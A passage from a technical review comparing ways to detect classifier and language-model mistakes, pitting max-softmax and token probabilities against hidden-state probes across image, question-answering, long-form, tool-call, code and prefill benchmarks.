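where a is the share of right answers. In the mixture with CIFAR-10, a is 0.452, so the lowest possible value is 189. Max-softmax is 49 above it and the Mahalanobis distance 30.

The paper's text names the Mahalanobis distance as best on only one test, SVHN, of the four whose new classes are similar to the old ones. But by the paper's AURC values, it was the best of the nine transformer scores on three of those tests and the worst on iWildCam.

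Part of this advantage doesn't require hidden states. On the CIFAR-10 mixture, the largest logit and the Mahalanobis distance both had an AUROC of 0.943, compared with 0.919 for max-softmax. Logits are not strictly blackbox, but they are much easier to expose than the activations of earlier layers.

The Mahalanobis distance also did badly on unseen members of known categories, with an AUROC of 0.576 against 0.818 for max-softmax. The network often classified these images correctly even though they were unlike its training data. A score that measures only distance from the training data can't separate these correct answers from mistakes.

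### The same test on medical images

In medicine, many of the mistakes that matter happen on images like those the classifier was trained on. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared max-softmax with eight other methods on six datasets. The images ranged from 28 × 28 to 512 × 512 pixels and included tissue slides, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina.

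Three of the rivals, ConfidNet, Trust Score and DUQ, use hidden states. DUQ is a classifier that measures confidence by an input's distance from the centre of each class. The other rivals included Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of three separately trained networks. Bernhardt and colleagues used the same architecture and dropout training throughout and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. They measured AUROC and how many mistakes a user would miss when referring 20% of the correct answers for checking.

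None of the eight methods was consistently better than max-softmax on either measure. Ensembles were more accurate than single networks but no better at detecting their remaining mistakes. Trust Score did well on some datasets but clearly worse than max-softmax on the kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the hidden states of different classes overlapped more.

Some of these comparisons are weak. The ultrasound dataset has only 780 images, which leaves about 156 for testing and roughly 40 mistakes to detect. DUQ was hard to tune and reached 56% accuracy on that dataset, compared with 74% for the ordinary classifier. Bernhardt and colleagues repeated the experiments with two more architectures and got the same result, but left out ConfidNet and DUQ because of the computation they required. Max-softmax had an AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset, but still missed a large share of the mistakes on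 most of them.

### The dispute over AURC

The two benchmarks measure success differently. Bernhardt and colleagues avoided risk–coverage curves because a more accurate classifier gets a better curve even if its confidence score is no better. Jaeger and colleagues wanted a measure that reflects accuracy, because some confidence methods change the classifier and users care about the mistakes that the confidence score fails to flag.

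Traub and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2022 benchmark, later agreed that evaluations should take accuracy into account but rejected AURC as the measure. On CIFAR-10, DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and better ranking than an entropy score with dropout averaging, yet the entropy score had the better AURC. This was due to a handful of very confident mistakes on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. AURC can therefore penalise a score heavily for flaws in the test set.

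Their replacement, AUGRC, separates the two influences. If a is accuracy,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

For two randomly chosen answers, the first term is half the chance that one is right, the other is wrong and the wrong one has the higher score. The second is half the chance that both are wrong. On CIFAR-100, the formula gives:

| | Ranking term | Accuracy term | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
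| Max-softmax | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.055 |
| ConfidNet | 0.022 | 0.036 | 0.057 |

ConfidNet ranked the answers better and had the worse total only because its classifier was less accurate. The total is the right figure for choosing a complete system, but only the ranking matters for deciding whether to read the activations of an existing model. AUROC on the same answers measures that ranking directly.

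Changing the measure reordered the leading methods on most datasets but did not produce a consistent winner. In the results of Traub and colleagues, as in the 2022 benchmark, no score beat max-softmax in every experiment. But max-softmax was not always the best score, and on ordinary CIFAR-10 images it came twelfth of 13. One method beat it on ordinary images from all six datasets, but this was also a form of max-softmax, computed with dropout averaging from a classifier trained with the DeepGamblers objective. On tissue from new hospitals, that method had a worse AUGRC than plain max-softmax (0.149 compared with 0.091).

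Max-softmax therefore remained the default mainly because it seldom performs much worse than other methods, even when it isn't the best, and because it needs no extra training, held-out images or choice of layer. Other methods have such requirements, which must be justified on each new dataset.

Judging density scores by how well they catch ordinary mistakes is unfair when the user wants to detect unfamiliar inputs, for example to decide when a classifier needs retraining, because that is a separate task. The comparison is fair when a paper promises to catch the classifier's mistakes. Bernhardt and colleagues found that methods known for detecting unfamiliar inputs had no consistent advantage in catching mistakes on familiar ones.

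### Later challenges and larger models

*DECIDER*, a 2024 method for detecting classifiers' failures, is a more recent challenge to max-softmax. Subramanyam and colleagues ask a language model to list the visible attributes of each class, such as whiskers for a cat. They then train a second classifier that uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, to match early-layer features from the base model to those attributes. Disagreement between the two classifiers signals a likely mistake. The researchers report that the method significantly outperformed max-softmax and their other baselines under corruption, class imbalance, changes of visual style and misleading correlations, such as waterbirds that nearly always appear against water.

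These gains can't be credited to the activations alone, because the second classifier also uses what CLIP and the language model learned from far more data. The main measures depend on a single threshold, set so that the share of accepted answers matches accuracy on held-out data. Under distribution shift, a score can do badly at that threshold even if it ranks the answers well.

The evidence for max-softmax comes mostly from fairly small networks. Traub and colleagues used only convolutional networks, and the 2022 benchmark used the base-sized vision transformer. That transformer was much more accurate than the convolutional networks on most datasets, but max-softmax ranked its answers about as well as theirs, so a better score could still have reduced the ranking error. The 2022 and 2024 benchmarks do not show whether hidden states could reduce ranking error in the much larger pretrained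 vision models of 2025 and 2026.

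## Language models: hidden states against token probabilities on a finished answer

With image classifiers, there was little reason to use anything beyond max-softmax. Hidden states should help more with language models, because next-token probabilities estimate how a text continues rather than whether an answer is true. Researchers usually test this with a **correctness probe**, a linear probe that predicts from a hidden state whether the model's answer is right.

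### Building a correctness probe

The procedure that Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, followed is typical:

1. Put questions with known answers to the model and let it reply freely, taking the most probable token at each step.
2. Compare each reply with the known answer and record a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong. Text matching is enough for most datasets, and another language model can judge the rest. Leave out refusals.
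3. Pick a layer and a token position, and store the hidden state h found there for every reply.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the 1 or 0 from h.
5. Repeat for other layers, and keep the one with the best AUROC on a separate set of validation questions.

The confidence score of a new answer is the probability of "right" that this classifier gives it.

The validation set matters because each reply has thousands of hidden states to probe, and the probe that scored best on the test questions would do so partly by luck. If the data contain several answers to each question, all the answers to a given question must also go on the same side of the split. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, identifies breaking this rule as one of two errors that inflated results in an earlier paper on the same model.

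*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes two common choices for the token position. One is to use the hidden state of the last token, which can draw on everything before it. The other is to average the hidden states of all the tokens in the response.

### The choice of token changes both scores

A model asked for the capital of Connecticut may reply, "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city…". Only "Hartford" determines whether the reply is correct. Orgad and colleagues use the term "exact answer tokens" for tokens like this, whose replacement would change whether the answer is correct, whatever text follows. They used a second language model to find these tokens.

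Token probabilities can use the same trick. Instead of the whole reply, the minimum-token score can cover only the exact answer, which leaves out odd choices of wording elsewhere. Orgad and colleagues tested both versions. These are the AUROCs for the instruction-tuned versions of two models on trivia questions (TriviaQA), pronouns that do or do not fit a gender stereotype (WinoBias), and maths:

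| Score | Mistral 7B: TriviaQA | WinoBias | Maths | Llama 3 8B: TriviaQA | WinoBias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum token, whole reply | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Minimum token, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Probe, last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

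With Mistral on TriviaQA, measuring at the exact answer adds 0.12 to the token score and 0.14 to the probe. The gap between the best probe and the ordinary minimum-token score is 0.22, but it falls to 0.10 when both are measured at the exact answer. With Llama 3, the gap at the same position is 0.04. In two of the six columns, Mistral on TriviaQA and Llama 3 on maths, the token score at the exact answer beats the probe at the last token. A comparison between probes and probabilities is therefore not very informative unless both use the same tokens.

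The remaining gap still combines the effect of access to hidden states with the effect of training on labelled answers, which only the probe had. On WinoBias, for example, token scores are close to chance, while the probe reaches 0.92 or 0.93. The sentences in WinoBias follow a few templates, so a trained probe might learn to recognise the kind of sentence that the model tends to get wrong. That would help catch mistakes on WinoBias but not elsewhere.

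Orgad and colleagues tested how well the probes generalize by training them on each of ten datasets and testing them on the others. In most cases, the minimum-token score at the exact answer, which needs no training, did about as well as the probes or better. The probes' AUROCs, though mostly above 0.5, are therefore not strong evidence of a general signal of truth. The probes kept an advantage mainly when the training and test tasks required similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common sense, and lost it when the skills differed.

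Their measure also favoured the probes, because it counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 on the grounds that a reversed signal is still informative. A user with no labelled answers for the new task would not know to reverse the score, and would trust the answers that were more likely to be wrong.

### The same labels, with and without hidden states

To separate the effect of training on labelled answers from the effect of access to hidden states, Liu and colleagues trained two random forests (averages of many decision trees) on the same labelled answers. The blackbox forest received 20 summaries of the output probabilities, such as the mean, minimum and maximum entropy over the tokens of the question and of the answer. The whitebox forest received the same 20 numbers, plus activations from the middle layer at the last token of the question and the last token of the answer.

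For a Llama model, this gives 8,192 activations, too many for a random forest to use well. Liu and colleagues kept 300 of them, choosing 100 by each of three criteria: the size of the activation's weight in a sparse linear model, its mutual information with the label, and its correlation with the label. On multiple-choice questions, they used a shorter list, with five probability features and the hidden state at the answer letter only.

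Each cell gives the AUROC of the blackbox forest and then of the whitebox one:

| Task | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.866 → 0.882 | 0.811 → 0.897 | 0.861 → 0.874 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.737 → 0.762 | 0.667 → 0.807 | 0.737 → 0.769 |
| WMT-14 (French to English) | 0.829 → 0.855 | 0.724 → 0.779 | 0.724 → 0.745 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.776 → 0.833 | 0.698 → 0.719 | 0.793 → 0.830 |

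The hidden states helped in all 12 cases, with an average gain of 0.044 and a median of 0.029. A few large gains for Llama 2 raised the average. Training alone helped less, with the blackbox forest beating the best untrained score in each case by 0.017 on average. However, a user could not know in advance which untrained score would be best. For Gemma on translation, for example, average entropy reached 0.811, while the probability of the least probable token reached 0.668.

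This is better evidence for hidden states than a probe that beats an untrained score, because both forests were trained on the same labels. But it doesn't show that the complete output lacks the information, because twenty summaries discard most of what tens of thousands of next-token probabilities contain, and some of the gain might come from recovering it. However, Liu and colleagues found that the middle layer generally worked slightly better than the last one, which fits the idea that earlier layers hold extra information.

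Llama 2's large gains on the two question-answering tasks call for further caution because much of the information was also available to another model from the text alone. In a third version of the experiment, Liu and colleagues ran Llama 2's answers through Gemma and trained the forest on Gemma's features instead. The AUROC was 0.925 on TriviaQA and 0.848 on CoQA, higher than with Llama 2's own hidden states.

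The gain also shrank for Gemma and Llama 3 when Liu and colleagues trained on CoQA and tested on TriviaQA, or the reverse. For these two models, the average advantage of the whitebox forest fell from 0.022 to 0.006, and Gemma's result on TriviaQA (0.861) was no better than the best untrained score (0.862). Llama 2 kept its large advantage. Between two groups of MMLU subjects, where only the topics differed, Gemma kept nearly all of its gain and Llama 3 kept a little over half. Orgad and colleagues found roughly the same pattern, in which the benefit shrank less with a change of topic than with a change of task.

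### When token confidence wins

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, got the opposite result. They put 500 TriviaQA questions to seven models and compared a probe with the length-normalised probability of the response:

| Model | Parameters | Token confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117M | 0.645 | 0.677 |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 0.575 | 0.583 |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 0.711 | 0.668 |
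| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 0.749 | 0.726 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 0.730 | 0.705 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 0.761 | 0.660 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 0.752 | 0.671 |

Token confidence had a higher AUROC than the probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The gaps were 0.02 to 0.04 for the three mid-sized models. With 500 questions, each AUROC has a sampling error of 0.02 to 0.03, so each of these gaps is little evidence on its own. For the two largest models, the AUROCs in the paper's results table give gaps of 0.101 and 0.081, though its text reports 0.157 and 0.087. These gaps are harder to attribute to sampling error, especially since the probe's AUROC is the best of five token positions, which favours the probe.

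Token position is probably an important part of the explanation. Roy and colleagues took hidden states only from the end of the question and the first few tokens of the response, while token confidence covered the whole response. If Qwen began by restating the question, the probe may have had to judge an answer that the model had not yet written. In Orgad and colleagues' results for Mistral, a probe reached 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.85 at the exact answer. The minimum-token score at the exact answer reached 0.75, so the early probe had almost no advantage over token probabilities in those results either.

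The number of labels may matter as much. Roy and colleagues held out a fifth of their 500 answers at a time, so each probe trained on about 400. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 activations per hidden state, and in that many dimensions a linear classifier can separate 400 examples perfectly without learning anything that applies to new ones. Token confidence avoids this problem because it has no parameters to fit. Roy and colleagues found the same pattern across token positions when they repeated their analysis with 100 and 250 questions, but these smaller samples don't show how a probe trained on several thousand labels would have done.

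To limit the overfitting, they first reduced each hidden state to between 97 and 184 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the hidden states vary most. This could discard the direction that separates right from wrong answers, but AUROC changed by at most 1–2% when they kept anywhere from 85% to 99% of the variance, so the reduction is unlikely to account for a gap of 0.08 or 0.10.

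Relative to token confidence, the probes did worst on the two models similar in size to those in the 2024 experiments. The other five are far smaller, so model size doesn't explain the result in any simple way. All seven models except Qwen lack post-training.

The two experiments also measured different things. Liu and colleagues added hidden states to probabilities, whereas Roy and colleagues compared the two separately. A linear probe can miss information that max-softmax contains, so it may perform worse than max-softmax alone and still improve a combined score. Roy and colleagues suggest combining the two scores but did not test this. Their results are a good reason not to replace token confidence with a probe trained on a few hundred answers, but they don't show that hidden states add no useful information.

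A weak baseline can have the opposite effect. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, trained random forests on the internals of six models, using about 5,200 TriviaQA questions. For Llama 2 13B, the best forest judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 60% when the model rated its own answer from 0 to 100. But that rating is a text-only score, so the baseline doesn't use the output probabilities. The best forest's features also included the entropy of the next-token distribution at every layer, which at the last layer is the model's output entropy.

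### Long answers

A biography or a medical explanation can contain dozens of claims, some true and some invented, so a single score for the whole text is of limited use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) therefore scored individual names, dates, citations and similar details, which they call entities. They had Claude 4 Sonnet look up each entity on the web and label it as supported or not. They then trained a linear probe near the end of the network to predict the label at every token, and used the highest score among an entity's tokens as the entity's score.

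Besides token entropy and perplexity (how improbable the chosen token was), the baselines included semantic entropy. This requires sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how widely they spread over the groups. The AUROCs were:

| Test data | Model | Best of the three baselines | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.760 | 0.854 |
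| LongFact | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.714 | 0.867 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.665 | 0.856 |
| HealthBench | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.647 | 0.873 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.938 | 0.918 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.842 | 0.948 |

On long answers the probe leads by 0.09 to 0.23, compared with an average gain of 0.044 from hidden states in Liu and colleagues' experiment with equal supervision. A plausible reason is that in a long text, uncertainty about the next token often reflects a choice of what to mention rather than doubt about whether it is true. A model listing a scientist's discoveries may have ten real ones to choose from, so its entropy will be high at the start of each name even if it gets every one right. A trivia question usually has one right answer, so probability spread over several names is a better sign of doubt.

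For the smaller model, the results on short answers support this reading, since plain token entropy beat the probe by 0.02. A shortage of labels can't explain that result, because the probe had trained on about 25,000 samples, although most of them were long. With the 70B model, the probe was well ahead on short answers too.

The gain on long answers is hard to attribute to hidden states alone. Obeso and colleagues did not train a blackbox meta-model on the same labels, so the gap includes whatever the training contributed. The labels also contain errors. In a check with planted mistakes, the labelling procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. It also counted an entity as hallucinated if the web search found too little information about it, so a probe could score well partly by recognising obscure names, including real ones.

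Probes transferred better from long answers to short ones than the reverse. On long text, a probe trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than one trained on long answers, while a probe trained only on long text lost less than 0.05 on short answers. The probes had no training on maths, but the one for the 70B model scored 0.864 at telling right solutions from wrong ones, against 0.793 for semantic entropy. For the 8B model, semantic entropy scored slightly higher than the probe, at 0.852 to 0.845. Orgad and colleagues' experiments would suggest a weaker result on an unfamiliar task, though they also found some unexplained transfer from trivia to maths.

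Obeso and colleagues raised the AUROC on LongFact to about 0.89 and 0.90 by training LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the model. Unlike a linear probe, adapters can change what the model writes, so they need an extra penalty during training to keep its behaviour close to the original. Even with adapters, a detector that wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine entities caught only about 70% of the invented ones. In a test where the system stopped and declined to answer if the score got too high, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also lost about half of the correct answers.

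### Tool calls

Language models increasingly use tools, for example by writing a command that deletes a file or books a flight. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) presents a whitebox meta-model that estimates whether such a command is correct before the software runs it.

The design resembles the 2018 meta-model for image classifiers, which used a probe on every layer to get a prediction from each. A language model needs no trained probes, because multiplying an intermediate layer's hidden state by the matrix that normally produces the logits gives a provisional prediction from that layer. This technique is called the logit lens. Subramani and colleagues decoded a whole provisional command from each layer and measured how similar it was to the final one. They reasoned that a command that took shape gradually over the later layers deserves more trust than one that changed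 drastically near the end, even if both have the same final probability. Their meta-model took these similarities and the product of the command's token probabilities as input.

As baselines, they recalibrated that product on the same 1,500 labelled commands. To compare the methods, they gave each correct command that the system ran a value of 1, each incorrect one a cost of c, and each withheld one 0. If p is the probability that a command is right, running it is worthwhile when

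p − (1 − p)c > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

When a mistake loses nine times as much utility as a success gains, the confidence threshold is 0.9. The table compares the stronger recalibrated baseline with a random forest on the layer similarities. Utility is averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1.

| Model | Calibration error, recalibrated | Calibration error, whitebox | Utility, recalibrated | Utility, whitebox |
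|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.118 | 0.144 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.063 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.027 | 0.041 | 0.057 | 0.095 |

The layers did not improve calibration, but they raised utility for all three models. When the penalty for a mistake was nine times the reward for a success, the recalibrated score had a utility of 0.000, the same as never running a command. Recalibration can assign an accurate 60% probability of being right to a group of commands, but it can't distinguish the safe commands from the others in the group. The whitebox forest identified a few commands as safe enough to run, which gave a utility of 0.01 to 0.02.

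Both methods used the same labels, so supervision doesn't explain the difference. But the baseline used only a single number, and a blackbox meta-model given the separate token probabilities might have narrowed the gap. On tools absent from its training data, the whitebox approach lost most of its advantage. A logistic version scored 0.114, 0.061 and 0.064 for the three models, about the same as the recalibrated baseline.

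A good confidence score for single commands is also not enough to tell whether a whole task will succeed. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that calibration at each step does not imply calibration over a run. Suppose a task has two steps and each is right 90% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, 81% of runs succeed, but if they always occur together, 90% do.

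### Reasoning models and code

Reasoning models write long chains of working before they answer, and answers that follow shorter chains are more often correct. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) therefore uses chain length as a baseline for every confidence score it tests. It also computes an AUROC after removing the part of each score that length predicts. Probes need the same check, because a hidden state late in a response may well indicate how long the response has been.

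Kirin tested whether hidden states add to length and token confidence in a 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning model that passes each token through its layers four times. On school maths problems, length and token confidence together reached an AUROC of 0.731, hidden states reached 0.745, and all of them combined reached 0.797. Adding the hidden states therefore raised the AUROC by 0.066 (95% interval 0.021 to 0.112).

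Kirin later found faults in the test behind this apparent gain. The model was allowed only 224 tokens per answer, and 61% of its answers were marked correct. With 448 tokens, 94% of the answers it completed were correct. Many of the answers marked wrong were therefore unfinished, and the probe may have been predicting whether the model would run out of tokens. The text given to the probe also sometimes stopped where the correct number first appeared, so its length depended on the label.

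On a set of 680 logic puzzles with computer-checked answers, hidden states added 0.111, and 0.106 when the baseline included measures of each question's difficulty. On 599 new questions, the gain over the baseline with difficulty measures was 0.032, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.098.

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3 doing hard mathematics. They decided beforehand that the probe had to beat the best method without hidden states by 0.05 AUROC to count as using information from inside the model. The probe, a small transformer that processed hidden states from each step of the reasoning, reached 0.81 for both models. The strongest baseline was a set of decision trees using 11 features of the written text, such as how often the model checked or retraced its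 work, and it reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's gain was statistically clear but below the threshold. Adding the probe's score to the text features gave better results than the text features alone, so the probe does provide some information that those features lack.

They also restarted the model many times from different points in each failed solution to see whether it could still succeed. In some failures, another attempt from any point might have worked. The 8B model's probe gave 47% of these a score of at least 0.5, which would pass them as correct. In others, the model could still have succeeded until one step ruined the solution, and the probe passed 81% of those. A stricter threshold would catch more of both kinds but would also reject more correct solutions.

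This weakness doesn't seem to be inherent in the hidden states. Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on the same layers, with the success rates of the restarts on failed solutions as labels. This probe tended to score the ruined solutions lower than the recoverable ones, the reverse of the first probe. The two probes' training also differed in several other ways, so the labels may not be the only reason for the reversal.

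Code can be labeled objectively because a program either passes its tests or fails them. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) trained probes on four open models and kept all the programs for one problem on the same side of the train-test split. On LiveCodeBench, which has algorithmic problems, the best single-token probe for each model reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90. On BigCodeBench, where programs must use existing software libraries, the range was 0.64 to 0.73. A recurrent network given the hidden states of every code token beat the best single-token probe in only one of eight comparisons.

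The high figures for LiveCodeBench may be due in large part to its mix of easy and hard problems. A probe at the first token of the response already reached 0.78 to 0.86. No code existed at that point, so the probe was probably detecting how hard the problem was for the model.

Klassert compared one probe with six methods that recalibrate an existing score. The probe had a Brier skill score of 0.59, and the best of the six methods had 0.47. The Brier skill score is the proportion by which a method reduces squared error compared with always predicting the average success rate. It depends on calibration as well as ranking, and Klassert gives no AUROC for token probabilities on the same programs, so these results don't show how much the hidden states improve the ranking of code.

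## Warning before the answer and ranking answers to the same question

Most of the tests so far compare a probe with token probabilities on a finished answer. Internal access can also be used to rank several answers to the same question, or to predict whether the model will answer correctly before it has written anything, when there is no answer probability yet. A probe can do well at this prediction just by recognising hard questions, but that doesn't help it rank answers, because the question is equally hard for every candidate.

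### The hidden state at the end of the prompt

In a step called prefill, a language model processes the whole prompt before it generates the first token of its answer. The hidden state at the last prompt token can contain information from the entire question, so before the user waits or pays for an answer, a probe on that state can flag a question the model may get wrong.

Scores such as sequence probability can't be computed before the model has written its answer. The model already has probabilities for the first token, but that token is often a word like "The", which has little to do with whether the answer will be right.

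Predicting correctness before the model answers limits how accurate the prediction can be. If the model samples its answers and gets a certain question right 70% of the time, the prompt contains no information about which attempts will fail, so the best possible estimate is 70% for every attempt. If the model always takes the most probable token, the prompt determines the answer, but a probe would have to predict the result of all the computation still to come.

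Roy and colleagues, whose probes mostly lost to token confidence, see early warning as the main reason to use probes at all. They compared a probe's AUROC at position zero, the end of the prompt, with its AUROC four tokens into the response:

| Model | Position 0 | Position 4 | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.619 | 0.633 | 0.864 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.481 | 0.551 | 0.596 |
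| Pythia-410M | 0.631 | 0.647 | 0.680 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.012 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.054 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.989 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.630 | 0.601 | 0.038 |

Two of the seven differences are significant at the 5% level, both in favour of position zero. Neither survives the Holm–Bonferroni correction for running several tests, although Roy and colleagues state that the one for Pythia-1.4B does. The correction requires the smallest of the seven p-values to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, and neither p-value is that low.

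A user would care more about whether probes at position zero beat chance than whether they beat probes at position four. They seem to beat chance in every model except Pythia-160M, but an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.66 makes the warning weak. The probes' best AUROCs over all five positions, such as 0.726 for Pythia-1.4B, are higher than the table's figures for positions zero and four. Unless those results come from different layers, the probes did best one to three tokens into the response.

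Small training sets may explain some of the weakness. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, also probed an instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B at the end of TriviaQA questions, and reached 0.758 where Roy and colleagues got 0.630. They had about 48,000 training questions instead of 400, and a simpler probe:

w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score(h) = (h − m) · w / |w|

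Here μ_right and μ_wrong are the average hidden states for questions the model got right and wrong, and m is the midpoint between them. Fitting the probe only requires estimating two averages, so it overfits less easily than logistic regression. It worked fairly well when trained on 160 questions, and with 2,560 it performed as well as with the full training set.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained such probes on trivia for six models and tested them on other subjects without retraining. For comparison, they trained a classifier on embeddings of the question text, which are lists of numbers that a separate OpenAI model computes. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six models:

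| Test questions | Probe | Question text |
|---|---|---|
| New trivia questions | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 |
| Countries of cities | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 |
| Simple sums | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 |

On trivia, the text classifier did better than the probe for five of the six models, perhaps because it had learned which topics each model was weak on. On the three other sets of factual questions, the probe did better in 17 of 18 comparisons. The hidden states therefore seem to contain information about a model's factual competence that isn't tied to particular topics. The probe also tended to give very low scores to questions that a model answered with "I don't know". But the probes were close to chance on school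 maths problems.

Probes trained on maths do better at it. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tested them on gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model with adjustable effort. Their text baseline used only word frequencies. The results are averages over three sets of maths problems, where the model's answer was the most common of five attempts:

| Reasoning effort | Model's accuracy | Probe AUROC | Word-frequency AUROC |
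|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

One likely reason for the probe's decline is that, with more reasoning, the outcome depends more on steps the model hasn't taken yet. A small neural network reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information may still be there in a form a linear probe can't use. But the same kind of network scored only 0.67 at medium effort, so these figures are probably noisy.

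On programming problems, word frequencies in the question were nearly as informative as the hidden states. For two Qwen coding models, the probes reached 0.91 and 0.90, compared with 0.86 and 0.84 for word frequencies. For a distilled DeepSeek model, word frequencies did slightly better, reaching 0.83 compared with 0.81 for the probe.

### Choosing a model before it answers

An early warning is most useful when the system can handle the question differently in response. Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes' predictions to choose which of several models would answer each problem. On the MATH benchmark, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

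Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, combined early prediction with a check on the finished answer. They compared the prefill state, at the last token of the prompt, with the answer state, at the last token of the answer. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models so that both states would predict correctness, then trained a linear probe on each. For the 4B model answering without extended reasoning, the AUROCs before and after fine-tuning were:

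| Questions | Question text only | Prefill state | Answer state |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.540 | 0.594 → 0.639 | 0.716 → 0.840 |
| MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) | 0.573 | 0.611 → 0.655 | 0.680 → 0.759 |
| BBH (general reasoning) | 0.714 | 0.735 → 0.762 | 0.752 → 0.914 |

The answer state was the better predictor on all three. Without fine-tuning, the prefill state beat the text classifier by only 0.02 to 0.05, and on BBH the answer state beat the prefill state by only 0.017. The higher figures come from a fine-tuned model, so they don't measure what a probe could find in the original.

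On a server with four model sizes (2B, 4B, 9B and 27B), the system works through them from smallest to largest:

1. Process the prompt with the current model and apply the prefill probe.
2. If the predicted chance of success is too low, skip to the next size without generating an answer.
3. Otherwise, generate an answer and apply the answer probe. Accept the answer if its score is high enough, or discard it and move to the next size.
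4. If no smaller model has produced an acceptable answer, use the 27B model's.

Skipping is cheap. The prefill checks on the three smaller models take 0.23 seconds together, while the 27B model needs about 30 seconds to answer a MedQA question. Each cell below gives the accuracy and the average time per question:

| Questions | 4B model for everything | 27B model for everything | HARISSA | HARISSA without skipping |
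|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 78.8%, 9.8 s | 88.4%, 29.9 s | 81.8%, 11.6 s | 75.5%, 13.3 s |
| MedMCQA | 63.1%, 7.8 s | 74.7%, 22.9 s | 60.2%, 7.1 s | 58.1%, 8.0 s |
| BBH | 82.8%, 5.7 s | 93.3%, 15.2 s | 91.3%, 8.1 s | 89.1%, 11.8 s |

The prefill probe made the system faster and more accurate on all three sets. Alkiek and colleagues emphasise a 12-point lead on MedQA over two earlier systems. Those systems always start with the 2B model, which gets only 46% of MedQA questions right, and both were slower and less accurate than using the 4B model for every question. Compared with the 4B model alone, HARISSA was 3 points more accurate on MedQA but took 1.8 seconds longer, and was 8.5 points more accurate on BBH but took 2.4 seconds longer. On MedMCQA, it was 3 points less accurate and 0.7 seconds faster.

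The prefill probe was less useful on a single device, where the system chose between answering directly and reasoning at length. Tuning set the skip threshold to zero on all three question sets, so the system always tried a direct answer first and relied on the answer probe to catch mistakes.

A system that can predict a mistake can't necessarily correct it. Roy and colleagues added the probe's direction to the hidden state at position zero, at six strengths in each of seven models, and corrected no wrong answers. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) used a probe to decide when a model should pause midway through a maths problem and ask a question. The probe predicted the final outcome reasonably well, but the interventions made right answers wrong as often as they corrected wrong ones.

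### Why difficulty cannot rank answers to one question

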